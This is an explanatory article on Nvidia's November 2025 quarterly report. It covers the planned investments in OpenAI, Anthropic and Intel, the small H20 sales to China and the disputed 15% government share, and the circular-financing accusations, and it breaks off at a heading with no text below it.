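# Nvidia's November 2025 quarterly report: the OpenAI and Anthropic investments, H20 sales and the circular-financing dispute

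## What is this filing, and what did Nvidia report in it?

Nvidia designs the chips that many AI companies use to train and run their models. On 19 November 2025 it filed a Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that a US-listed company must file with the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers the 13 weeks that ended on 26 October 2025, which Nvidia calls the third quarter of fiscal 2026 because its fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January.

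### What a Form 10-Q is

A company files a 10-Q after each of its first three fiscal quarters. After the fourth, it files a longer annual report, Form 10-K, with independently audited financial statements. The statements in a 10-Q are unaudited, according to the SEC's investor glossary entry *Form 10-Q*.

An independent accountant must still review quarterly statements before the company files them, under a rule described in the SEC's *Auditor Association with Interim Financial Statements* (2001). A review is much less thorough than an audit: the accountant questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line, but does not test the underlying records. The company need not mention the review, and must include the accountant's report only if it does. Nvidia included no report. On its balance sheet, the figures for 26 October 2025 are unaudited, while the comparison figures for 26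 January 2025 come from the audited annual accounts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and chief financial officer, Colette Kress, each signed a certificate that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits nothing that would make it misleading, and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certified that they had told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the company's financial controls and any fraud involving management. Each signed a second, shorter certificate under a federal criminal statute.

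A 10-Q is the company's own account of its business. The company faces legal penalties for false statements in it, but the SEC does not vouch for its contents. The SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains that the agency sets the topics a company must cover and that its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years.

The SEC has proposed letting companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. A company that chose half-yearly reports would no longer publish a third-quarter 10-Q like this one. *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) argues that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

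### The press release and the earnings call

On the same day, Nvidia also published its results in a press release and a written commentary by Kress. Both were attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a shorter report that companies use to announce important events. Huang and Kress then held a conference call with analysts at 2 p.m. Pacific time. According to the SEC's *How to Read an 8-K*, the 8-K usually summarizes financial statements that appear in full in the 10-Q.

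Nvidia "furnished" the release and the commentary to the SEC rather than "filing" them, which exempts them from some of the liability that securities law attaches to misleading statements in filed documents. SEC rules give the financial part of a 10-Q a similar exemption from one of the same provisions, so the label is a poor guide to how far one can trust each document, and the certificates and contents matter more.

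The press release is partly promotional. Huang is quoted calling sales of Blackwell, Nvidia's main line of AI chips at the time, "off the charts". The quarter's listed highlights include a partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In the 10-Q's risk factors, Nvidia warns that it might never sign a binding contract to invest in OpenAI, but the release doesn't include that warning beside the highlight.

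Unlike the 10-Q, the release includes a revenue forecast for the following quarter, $65 billion plus or minus 2%. It also includes "non-GAAP" figures, which depart from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US rules. Nvidia's non-GAAP profit leaves out, among other items, the cost of paying employees in shares and the gains on its investments. The two measures of net income were close this quarter, at $31.8 billion non-GAAP and $31.9 billion under GAAP.

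### Where the disclosures sit

The 10-Q runs to 44 pages before the certificates, and the passages that later caused argument lie scattered through it.

| Part of the filing | Matter that bears on the disputes |
|---|---|
| Financial statements (Part I, Item 1) | Revenue, profit, cash, receivables, inventory |
| Notes to the statements (Part I, Item 1) | Note 8: largest customers' shares of receivables; inventory by stage of production. Note 9: a lease guarantee for an unnamed partner. Note 11: commitments to suppliers and cloud companies, and planned investments. Note 13: largest customers' shares of revenue; sales by region |
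| Management's discussion (Part I, Item 2) | Reasons for the quarter's results; sales of the H20 chip in China; Nvidia's reliance on an AI company that rents from its customers |
| Risk factors (Part II, Item 1A) | Warnings about unfinished investments, guarantees, supply commitments and export controls |

The notes are part of the financial statements and explain how particular figures arise. Management's discussion is the company's own interpretation of its results. Risk factors are warnings that lawyers tend to draft broadly, so listing a risk is weak evidence that anyone at Nvidia expected it to happen. A 10-Q doesn't have to repeat every risk, and Nvidia included only those that had changed materially since its last annual report and its two earlier quarterly reports.

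### The quarter's results

Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion, up 62% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Data-center products brought in $51.2 billion, about 90% of the total and up 66% from a year earlier. Data-center revenue included $43.0 billion from computing and $8.2 billion from the networking equipment that links chips together. Gaming, Nvidia's original business, brought in $4.3 billion.

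Nvidia's net income, its profit after all costs and taxes, was $31.9 billion, or about 56% of revenue. Its pre-tax profit included about $1.4 billion of paper gains on shares it still held in other companies. These gains were small compared with the $36.0 billion it earned from operations.

At the end of the quarter, Nvidia held $60.6 billion in cash, cash equivalents and marketable securities, up from $43.2 billion in January, and had $8.5 billion of debt. Most of the securities were US government and corporate debt, and $3.9 billion was stock in listed companies. Nvidia's operations generated $23.8 billion of cash during the quarter, and the company spent $12.5 billion buying back shares.

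Nvidia's revenue has since grown to $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026, compared with $44.1 billion a year earlier, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

### How the chips reach an AI company

An AI developer may train its models on Nvidia chips without ever buying one. Typically, Nvidia sells its chips to a manufacturer, which builds them into servers and sells the servers to a cloud company. The cloud company installs them in a data center and rents the computing power to the AI developer. Nvidia counts its revenue when it sells the chips to the manufacturer.

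Nvidia calls a company that buys from it directly a direct customer. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, and cloud companies that buy chips and arrange the assembly themselves. Indirect customers buy Nvidia products through direct customers. These include cloud companies too, as well as businesses, public bodies and "neoclouds", newer firms that specialize in renting out AI chips. A developer that only rents computing power is one step further from Nvidia, because it buys a service rather than hardware.

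Sales by region give some idea of how much of Nvidia's revenue passes through manufacturers. Nvidia sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters. Taiwan, home to many of the world's server makers, accounted for $13.8 billion, or 24% of the total. Nvidia estimated that 86% of its data-center revenue from Taiwanese customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe.

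The same arrangement can make Nvidia dependent on a company that never pays it. In management's discussion, Nvidia estimates that a "meaningful" part of the quarter's revenue came from a single "AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but it is fairly safe to infer that it is OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress also said that Nvidia serves OpenAI through its cloud partners Microsoft Azure, Oracle's cloud business and the neocloud CoreWeave.

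The size of this "meaningful" amount is unknown. Nvidia cannot get the figure from its invoices, because they do not name the developer. It estimates sales to indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and those sales are presumably even harder to link to a company that rents from several clouds. A cloud company can also move its machines from one tenant to another, so it is not obvious which chips to assign to OpenAI.

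Nvidia still depends indirectly on AI developers. If a large developer could no longer pay for the computing power it had reserved, the cloud companies would have less reason to order more of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia similarly warns in the filing that less-capitalized companies may struggle to finance large projects, which could delay its customers' deployments.

### A few large customers

Four direct customers each accounted for more than 10% of revenue in the quarter. Nvidia labels them A to D and gives their shares as 22%, 15%, 13% and 11%. Together they made up 61% of revenue, or roughly $35 billion, of which Customer A spent about $12.5 billion. A year earlier, only three direct customers exceeded 10%, at 12% each.

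The money that customers owed Nvidia was just as concentrated. On 26 October 2025, four direct customers owed 65% of it, with shares of 22%, 17%, 14% and 12%. In January there were two large debtors, which owed 17% and 16%.

Nvidia names none of these companies. US accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Both lists begin with 22%, but the filing doesn't show that the biggest buyer is also the biggest debtor. A customer's share of revenue depends on how much it bought over the whole quarter, while its share of the debt depends on how much it had yet to pay on the last day. A company that bought heavily in August and paid in October would rank high on the first list and might be missing from the second. Readers also can't use the letters to track a customer over time, because Customer A may be a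 different company in each report.

These percentages also don't measure how much Nvidia relies on any single user of its chips. If Customer A is a server maker, its 22% may come from orders by a dozen cloud companies. A cloud company that buys through several server makers may account for more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue without appearing on the list. Nvidia says some indirect customers individually reach that level, but it doesn't disclose how many or what their shares are.

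### Receivables, inventory and supply commitments

Much of the later argument turns on three balances.

Accounts receivable are what customers owe for goods already delivered and counted as revenue. Nvidia's stood at $33.4 billion, up from $23.1 billion in January. Receivables normally rise with sales, so analysts often convert them into days sales outstanding (DSO), a rough measure of how long customers take to pay. DSO is receivables divided by the quarter's revenue, times the days in the quarter. For Nvidia this is $33.4 billion divided by $57.0 billion, times 91, or about 53 days. Kress gave the same figure in the commentary attached to the Nvidia 8-K, down from 54 days a quarter earlier.

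Nvidia's inventory of unsold products and materials almost doubled, from $10.1 billion in January to $19.8 billion in October. The October figure consisted of $4.2 billion in raw materials, $8.7 billion in work in process (unfinished products) and $6.8 billion in finished goods.

Nvidia reported $50.3 billion in supply commitments, which are promises to pay suppliers for future parts and manufacturing capacity. Nearly all of this is payable by the end of fiscal 2027, in January 2027. Nvidia discloses the total in Note 11, but most of it is not on the balance sheet because a company does not usually record a purchase as a debt until the goods arrive. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though possibly at a cost.

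Investors and critics read the filing to see how firmly Nvidia had committed to investing in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chipmaker Intel. They also looked for sales of the H20, the data-center AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits. The filing showed only about $50 million in H20 revenue under licenses that the US government had granted in August 2025. Some of them suspected that Nvidia was financing its own sales by investing in customers who then used the money to buy its chips, and they saw the growth in receivables and inventory as a sign of trouble.

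## How firm were the commitments to OpenAI, Anthropic and Intel?

When Nvidia filed its 10-Q, its firmest commitment was to invest $5 billion in Intel. Its commitment to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic was less firm, and it was hardly committed at all to the largest announced investment, up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia had signed contracts for at most $15 billion of the possible $115 billion, and it had not yet paid any of it.

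| | Intel | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Nvidia had made | A commitment to invest | An agreement to invest | A letter of intent |
| When | Quarter to 26 October 2025 | November 2025 | Quarter to 26 October 2025 |
| Amount in the 10-Q | $5 billion | Up to $10 billion | None given |
| What still had to happen | Regulatory approval | "Certain closing conditions" | A definitive agreement (the binding contract), then completion |
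| Part of the $6.5 billion total for investment commitments | Yes | No | No |

### Intel: a fixed sum awaiting approval

Nvidia and Intel, which makes processors for PCs and servers, announced their deal on 18 September 2025. Nvidia would buy $5 billion of Intel's common stock at $23.28 a share, and the two companies would design several generations of data-center and PC products together.

In the 10-Q, Nvidia writes that it has "committed" to invest in Intel, a word it does not use for the other two deals. It gives a single figure for the amount and names regulatory approval as the only condition. Approval was uncertain, since large share purchases in the United States can need antitrust clearance, but this condition didn't leave Nvidia free to change its mind. Nvidia also had little reason to withdraw, because by November Intel's shares were trading well above the agreed price.

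Nvidia's warnings about Intel mostly concern what might happen after the purchase. Nvidia says it may not realize the strategic benefits, which depend partly on whether Intel can increase production and deliver competitive technology on schedule.

### Anthropic: a signed contract with a ceiling

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced its deal with Nvidia and Microsoft on 18 November 2025, the day before Nvidia filed the 10-Q. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and to contracting for up to 1 gigawatt more, measured by the electrical power the data centers need. On the earnings call, Kress said that Anthropic's commitment would initially cover up to 1 gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's then-current and next generations.

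The 10-Q's passages on Anthropic cover only Nvidia's side, an agreement to invest up to $10 billion, "subject to certain closing conditions". These conditions must be met before money and shares change hands. If one isn't, the investor can usually withdraw without breaking the contract. Nvidia doesn't list the conditions there, or give a minimum investment, a share price or a date.

Judging by the filing, the Anthropic agreement was weaker than the Intel one. Nvidia had signed a contract with Anthropic and could not simply ignore it, but a reader could not work out the minimum Nvidia would have to pay, because "up to" sets only a maximum.

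### OpenAI: an opportunity to invest

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, which outlines a deal the parties plan to make. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks.

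Two months later, Nvidia and OpenAI still had only the letter. In its 10-Q, Nvidia describes it as "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest in OpenAI", without mentioning the $100 billion or the 10 gigawatts in that description.

Nvidia never calls the letter "non-binding". It uses that word in a different warning, about governments and companies that publicly announce plans to buy its products and may not follow through. Still, it is right to read the letter as non-binding so far as the investment goes, for several reasons:

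- An opportunity is something that Nvidia could decline.
- Nvidia warns that there is "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" on the OpenAI opportunity. Had the letter already obliged it to invest, the investment would not have depended on a further agreement.
- Nvidia left the letter out of its total for investment commitments, although it had signed the letter before the date of that total.

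The general warning that an investment might not be completed "on expected terms, if at all" is much weaker evidence, because Nvidia applies it to all three deals, including the firm commitment to Intel, in its discussion of liquidity.

A letter of intent can create some duties. Companies often promise to keep talks confidential or to negotiate only with each other for a time, and US courts have sometimes enforced a promise to negotiate in good faith. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company that broke such a promise could owe the other side its lost profits. Nvidia has not published the OpenAI letter, so outsiders cannot rule out a similar promise, but a duty to negotiate would not by itself require Nvidia to invest $100 billion.

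Nvidia says in its risk factors that the timing and size of its investments will depend partly on whether its partners manage to build and use AI infrastructure. This also fits the idea of payment in stages, since Nvidia would presumably pay more slowly if OpenAI took longer to build.

Nvidia adds that its own cash might limit what it can invest. It held $60.6 billion in October, well short of $100 billion, but its operations had generated $66.5 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year. If business stayed strong, it could probably have afforded the full plan over several years.

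### What the $6.5 billion total includes

Nvidia had $6.5 billion in investment commitments as of 26 October 2025, according to Note 11 to its financial statements. Of this, $5 billion was for Intel. Nvidia does not itemize the remaining $1.5 billion.

The total excludes Anthropic because Nvidia signed that agreement in November, after the quarter had ended. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose important events that occur between the end of the quarter and the filing, but it does not add new commitments to the quarter-end figures. Nvidia therefore described the Anthropic agreement in the same paragraph as the total. With Anthropic included, the total on the day of filing would have been up to $16.5 billion, assuming nothing else had changed.

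OpenAI is missing because Nvidia had an opportunity to invest, not a commitment. The date doesn't explain the absence, since Nvidia signed the letter during the quarter.

The $6.5 billion also leaves out money that Nvidia had already invested. Nvidia recorded its shares in private companies at $8.2 billion on 26 October, up from $3.8 billion three months earlier. Net additions accounted for $3.7 billion of the increase, and gains in the value of shares it already owned accounted for most of the rest. Nvidia was investing faster even before the Anthropic agreement, which alone could cost more than the recorded value of all its private holdings.

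### What Kress and Huang told analysts

Kress's main statement about OpenAI on the call matched the filing. She said Nvidia had "the opportunity to invest in the company" and was "working toward a definitive agreement". She also said Nvidia was glad to support OpenAI as it added its own infrastructure alongside the cloud capacity it rented.

A few sentences later, Kress was less careful, listing Nvidia's "strategic investments" in Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and others without saying that they were at different stages. Nvidia had signed the Anthropic agreement but not completed it, and had not signed an agreement for the new OpenAI investment.

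Huang went further, saying that "we invested in them" and calling OpenAI a company "that we have a share of". This may well have been true, because Nvidia had reportedly put about $100 million into OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, but it was not true of the investment announced in September 2025. Huang did not distinguish between the two, so a listener could easily have concluded that Nvidia had already made the larger investment.

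Any OpenAI shares that Nvidia held in October 2025 were included in the $8.2 billion of private holdings on its balance sheet, along with its stakes in many other companies, so their recorded value was less than $8.2 billion. A buyer may have paid more than the recorded value, because Nvidia records such shares at cost and changes the figure only if their value is impaired or a comparable sale establishes a new price.

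### Huang's reasons for investing

Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, asked on the call how Nvidia would divide its cash between buying back shares and investing in other companies, and what its criteria were for deals like those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Huang first discussed Nvidia's own growth, saying that suppliers rely on its forecasts because they know it has the money to honor its orders. He then said that buybacks would continue, and turned to the investments.

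Huang said all the investments were meant to extend the reach of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Developers who write for CUDA have a reason to keep buying Nvidia hardware. Investing in an AI company also lets Nvidia's engineers work more closely with the company's engineers, so that the company's models run well on Nvidia's systems and future systems suit those models.

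Huang also predicted "extraordinary returns" from OpenAI. He pointed out that Nvidia would receive a stake in OpenAI "rather than giving up a share of our company". He was probably alluding to AMD, a rival chipmaker, though he didn't name it. In October 2025, AMD had given OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing if OpenAI deployed enough AMD chips and other targets were met.

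The argument about reach is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic relied heavily on chips designed by Google and Amazon, which left Nvidia a lot of business to win. But Huang overstated the point when he said that Anthropic would be on Nvidia's architecture for the first time. Nvidia also used the phrase "for the first time" in that day's press release. Less than a month earlier, Anthropic had said that it used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia.

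Huang said that everything OpenAI did already ran on Nvidia, so an investment could not extend Nvidia's reach there much further. It could still help OpenAI grow and discourage it from moving work to AMD or to the custom chips it was planning with Broadcom. Huang mentioned growth but not the threat from rivals. Critics instead saw the investment as Nvidia paying for its own sales.

Huang also did not answer the question about criteria. He gave no limit on the total, no required return and no rule for choosing companies. Nvidia is more cautious in the 10-Q's risk factors, where it warns that it could lose all of an investment, that it may be unable to sell shares in private companies, and that its holdings are concentrated in particular industries.

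### What became of the investments

Nvidia completed its purchase of Intel shares on 29 December 2025, after US antitrust clearance. It paid the agreed $5 billion for about 215 million shares. Intel's share price had risen sharply since September, so Nvidia immediately had a large paper profit.

Profit on the Intel shares helped lift Nvidia's net income to roughly $43 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia's non-GAAP profit, which excludes that boost, was $39.6 billion.

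Nvidia also went ahead with its investment in Anthropic. Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and said it included part of the money Nvidia and Microsoft had promised in November. Later that month, Nvidia listed the investment among the highlights of its results.

The OpenAI letter did not lead to the deal announced in September. In early February 2026, Huang told reporters that the $100 billion had never been a commitment. He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount, and Nvidia would decide one step at a time. This matched the wording of the 10-Q but not the impression Huang had given on the call.

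A smaller investment took its place. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, of which $30 billion was to come from Nvidia, $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia's $30 billion was less than a third of the September maximum, but twice what it had agreed to put into Intel and Anthropic together. In March, Huang said that an investment of $100 billion was probably no longer possible because OpenAI was expected to go public.

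Nvidia had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic by November 2026, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Nvidia spent the $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same period a year earlier. The total covers many companies, so it can't be used to work out how much Nvidia had paid to either developer. Nvidia's revenue about doubled over the year, reaching $115.8 billion in the latest quarter according to Nvidia, while these share purchases rose from about 3% of nine-month revenue to about 20%.

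Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, and Kress took over on an interim basis (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that he expected Kress to continue investing, but with "a little more conservatism".

Nvidia has also taken on a much larger conditional obligation connected with OpenAI, agreeing to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease payments for a data-center campus in Ohio. The campus is meant to supply OpenAI's first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity at the site. The guarantee takes effect gradually as the site is built, and Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

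## Why did the H20 earn only about $50 million, and was the government owed 15%?

The H20 earned only about $50 million because Chinese companies bought very few of the chips, even after the US government allowed some sales. Officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue, which would be about $7.5 million or more, but the government had not published any rule requiring Nvidia to pay it.

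### From a $4.5 billion charge to $50 million in sales

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, so a Chinese buyer could not avoid it by taking delivery in another country.

By then Nvidia had built up H20 stock and promised to buy more parts. In the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it no longer expected to sell and purchases it no longer needed. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 60.5% that quarter and 72.4% in the next. The charge accounted for about ten percentage points of the difference.

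Nvidia later recovered a little of this. In the quarter to 27 July 2025, it sold about $650 million of H20 chips to an unrestricted customer outside China, according to its August 2025 10-Q. Because it had already written off some of that stock, it reversed $180 million of the charge, which reduced its costs. Fortune (2025) wrongly reported in August that the $180 million had benefited Nvidia's "topline", meaning its revenue.

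In August 2025, the US government granted Nvidia licenses to sell certain H20 products to certain customers based in China. Kress told analysts that month that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips in the October quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Nvidia sold about $50 million, less than 0.1% of the quarter's $57.0 billion revenue. The H20 had brought in about $4.6 billion in the quarter when the license requirement began.

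H20 sales do not seem to have picked up after the quarter. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress said they were about $50 million for the quarter. The 10-Q, filed more than three weeks after the quarter ended, gives the same figure for all sales under the licenses up to the filing date. Both figures are approximate, so Nvidia could have made a few small sales in between.

### Why the licenses brought so few sales

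A license allowed Nvidia to ship chips, but sales also depended on Chinese companies wanting them and being free to buy them. Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, but she did not say which mattered more.

Nvidia writes in its 10-Q that the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and "restricted customers from purchasing, importing, or using" its data-center products, including those designed to comply with US export controls. Chinese authorities also publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, after US lawmakers proposed making certain features mandatory in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had any, but says the questions discouraged customers.

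On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulators also published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. They objected that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products. US export controls required Nvidia to do this, so it could not both comply with US law and satisfy the Chinese regulators.

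Competition probably explains less of the collapse than pressure from Beijing does. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were improving, but they are unlikely to have replaced billions of dollars of quarterly H20 sales within six months. The comparison with earlier sales is imperfect, because some Chinese companies may have stockpiled H20 chips early in 2025 in case the United States tightened its rules.

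Nvidia writes that it has "effectively been foreclosed" from competing in China's data-center computing market, but it gives two different explanations. In one passage, it says it cannot deliver a competitive product that both governments will approve. In another, it says US export controls have shut it out, and treats Chinese restrictions as a further obstacle if those controls change.

The first explanation fits the H20 better, since Nvidia had US licenses and still could not sell many chips. US controls mattered too, because they prevented Nvidia from offering a better chip that Chinese companies might have found harder to turn down. But Nvidia was pressing the US government to let it sell more in China, so it had a reason to emphasize the US restrictions.

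### What the fall in China revenue shows

Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, fell from $8.1 billion in the October 2024 quarter to $3.0 billion a year later, or from 23% of total revenue to 5%.

The $5.2 billion fall shows that Nvidia was selling much less to Chinese companies, but how much of it came from the H20 is unclear because Nvidia does not break down its China revenue by product. Lost H20 sales probably account for a large part, since Nvidia was selling the chip in China in late 2024.

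The H20 accounted for less than 2% of the remaining $3.0 billion, and Fortune (2025) reported in November that data-center chip sales to China were "essentially nil", so the figure doesn't mean that Nvidia still had a large data-center business there. The rest of the $3.0 billion could include gaming chips, products for cars, and parts that Chinese manufacturers built into machines for customers elsewhere.

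Nvidia assigns revenue by the direct customer's headquarters, so the China figure can also miss Chinese users and include users elsewhere. For example, Nvidia counts chips that a Chinese company buys through a Taiwanese server maker under Taiwan, and chips that a Hong Kong server maker resells in Europe under China.

Nvidia had only just adopted this measure. It previously sorted revenue by billing address, and by that method it had reported $5.4 billion for China in the October 2024 quarter. Nvidia recalculated its earlier figures for the new filing, which raised that one to $8.1 billion, so the fall from $8.1 billion to $3.0 billion is a fair comparison.

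The decline was also recent. In the first six months of the fiscal year, revenue from customers headquartered in China rose by about half from a year earlier, even though Nvidia sold no H20 chips to customers based in China from May to July. Over the first nine months, it fell only about 4%, from $17.2 billion to $16.6 billion.

### What officials said about the 15%

The Trump administration announced in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received 15% of the proceeds. In its November 10-Q, Nvidia says officials "have expressed an expectation" that the government will receive "15% or more" of revenue from licensed sales. Nvidia adds that the government has not published a regulation codifying the requirement.

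A 15% share of H20 sales would have been $7.5 million, a trivial amount for a company that earned $31.9 billion in the quarter. If Nvidia had sold the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that Kress thought possible, the government's share would have been $300 million to $750 million. That would have been more than 15% of Nvidia's profit on the chips, because officials wanted a share of revenue rather than profit.

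Nvidia's wording had changed since its previous 10-Q, three months earlier.

| | August 2025 10-Q | November 2025 10-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue under the August licenses | None | About $50 million |
| Share that officials expected | 15% | "15% or more" |
| Sales that the share would cover | Licensed H20 sales | Licensed sales of Nvidia's products |
| Regulation requiring payment | None published | None published |
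| What might lead to litigation and higher costs | Any request for a share | A regulation requiring payment |
| Access to China's data-center market | Nvidia might lose it | Nvidia had effectively lost it |

By November, the government's expected share could exceed 15% and apply to chips other than the H20. Nvidia did not explain the change. Less than three weeks later, President Trump announced a 25% share of sales of a more powerful chip, so officials may already have been discussing new terms.

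Nvidia also stopped warning about "any request" for a share and warned instead about a regulation that would require it to pay one. This suggests that Nvidia did not think it had to pay until the government made a formal rule. In the November filing, Nvidia also warned that it might be unable to pass all or any of the fee on to its customers.

There is no good evidence that Nvidia owed the government $7.5 million when it filed the 10-Q. An official's expectation of payment does not create a debt, and Nvidia does not report a payment or a specific liability for one. However, the licenses themselves could have required payment. Nvidia writes that licenses "have already and may in the future" be temporary, impose burdensome conditions or include financial requirements, but it's unclear whether "already" applies to all three.

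### Could the government legally take a share?

Lawyers and trade experts raised two main objections in August 2025, one of them constitutional. Article I of the US Constitution bars export taxes: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has enforced this strictly, ruling in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) that the government could not apply a harbor tax to exports because the tax depended on the value of the cargo and was not a fee for services the exporter had used. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness, since it rises with the value of the sale and not with the cost of handling a license.

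The other objection was that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export license application. The government could reply that it wanted a share of later sales, not an application fee, but that reply is weak if a company had to promise the share to get its license.

The administration mostly defended the arrangement as a good bargain. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down to 15%. He called the H20 obsolete, implying that the United States gave up little by allowing the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the deal could be a model for other industries. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics.

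The government's best legal argument is probably that Nvidia agreed to pay, and that a voluntary payment is not a tax. But Nvidia had no other legal way to sell the H20 in China, and US courts often bar the government from requiring someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit.

The government could also argue that the constitutional ban does not cover the H20. The ban protects goods exported "from any State", but Nvidia's suppliers make most of its chips in Asia. According to the 10-Q, Nvidia stores a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. A chip that travels from Taiwan to China without entering the United States is hard to call an export from a US state. This argument would not overcome the 2018 law on license fees.

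A court challenge was unlikely in any case. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they needed the government's permission to sell and had little to gain from fighting over such small sums.

### The H200 and the 25% tariff

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25%. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but its raw processing speed is more than six times that of the H20.

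This time the government wrote formal rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presume it would refuse them, as it had before. Exporters had to show that there were enough chips for US customers, keep sales to China below half the volume sold in the United States, and have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

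The 25% share became an import tariff. Trump imposed it on certain advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and chips bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. The importer pays the tariff when they enter.

This arrangement is easier to defend than the 15% share. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the government collects a tariff at the border without charging for a license. A challenger could still argue that it is in effect an export tax, because the government requires the chips to pass through the United States and exempts those imported for US data centers. Section 232 at least gave officials a published legal basis for collecting the money, which they lacked for the H20.

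The new rules did not quickly revive Nvidia's sales in China. In February 2026, Kress said that the US government had approved small amounts of H200 chips for customers there, but that Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them. She did not know whether China would let the chips in.

In November 2026, Nvidia forecast $130.0 billion in revenue for the following quarter and assumed that none of it would come from data-center computing products in China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026). Nvidia had made the same assumption a year earlier, when the H20 was the best chip it could offer there. The assumption applies only to the forecast, so Nvidia may have sold some H200 chips to China earlier in 2026 and left China out of the forecast because it could not predict further sales.

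## Do the figures show Nvidia financing its own sales?

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia put money into some of its customers, but too little to account for more than a small part of its sales. The figures gave little support to the more serious charge that its accounts hid unpaid bills and unsold chips. In 2026, Nvidia's customer funding grew much faster than its sales, which strengthened the critics' case that it was financing its own sales.

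### What the critics alleged

Shanaka Perera, a newsletter writer on Substack, made the harshest accusation in an essay posted soon after the results. Perera alleged a $610 billion circular-financing fraud across the AI industry, citing Nvidia's receivables, inventory and cash flow as signs that customers were not paying and chips were not selling.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, wrote on X that suppliers were funding almost all of the customers and that demand from end users was tiny. He also said that AI companies in these deals recorded revenue in a suspicious way, which was closer to Perera's charge.

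Burry said Nvidia was "clearly Cisco". He did not compare it with Enron, the energy company that hid debts in off-balance-sheet entities and collapsed in 2001. Cisco made real profits selling networking equipment during the dot-com boom, then wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory when demand fell. The comparison therefore does not imply that Nvidia's accounts are dishonest.

Jim Chanos, a short seller who had bet against Enron, said Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so they could order its chips. He compared Nvidia to Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker that lent heavily to its customers and lost money when many of them failed.

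In late November 2025, Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page memo responding to claims by Burry and Perera. The company denied using special-purpose entities to hide debt or relying on vendor financing to increase revenue. Vendor financing means lending to customers, investing in them or guaranteeing their debts so they can buy the seller's products.

### Were customers failing to pay?

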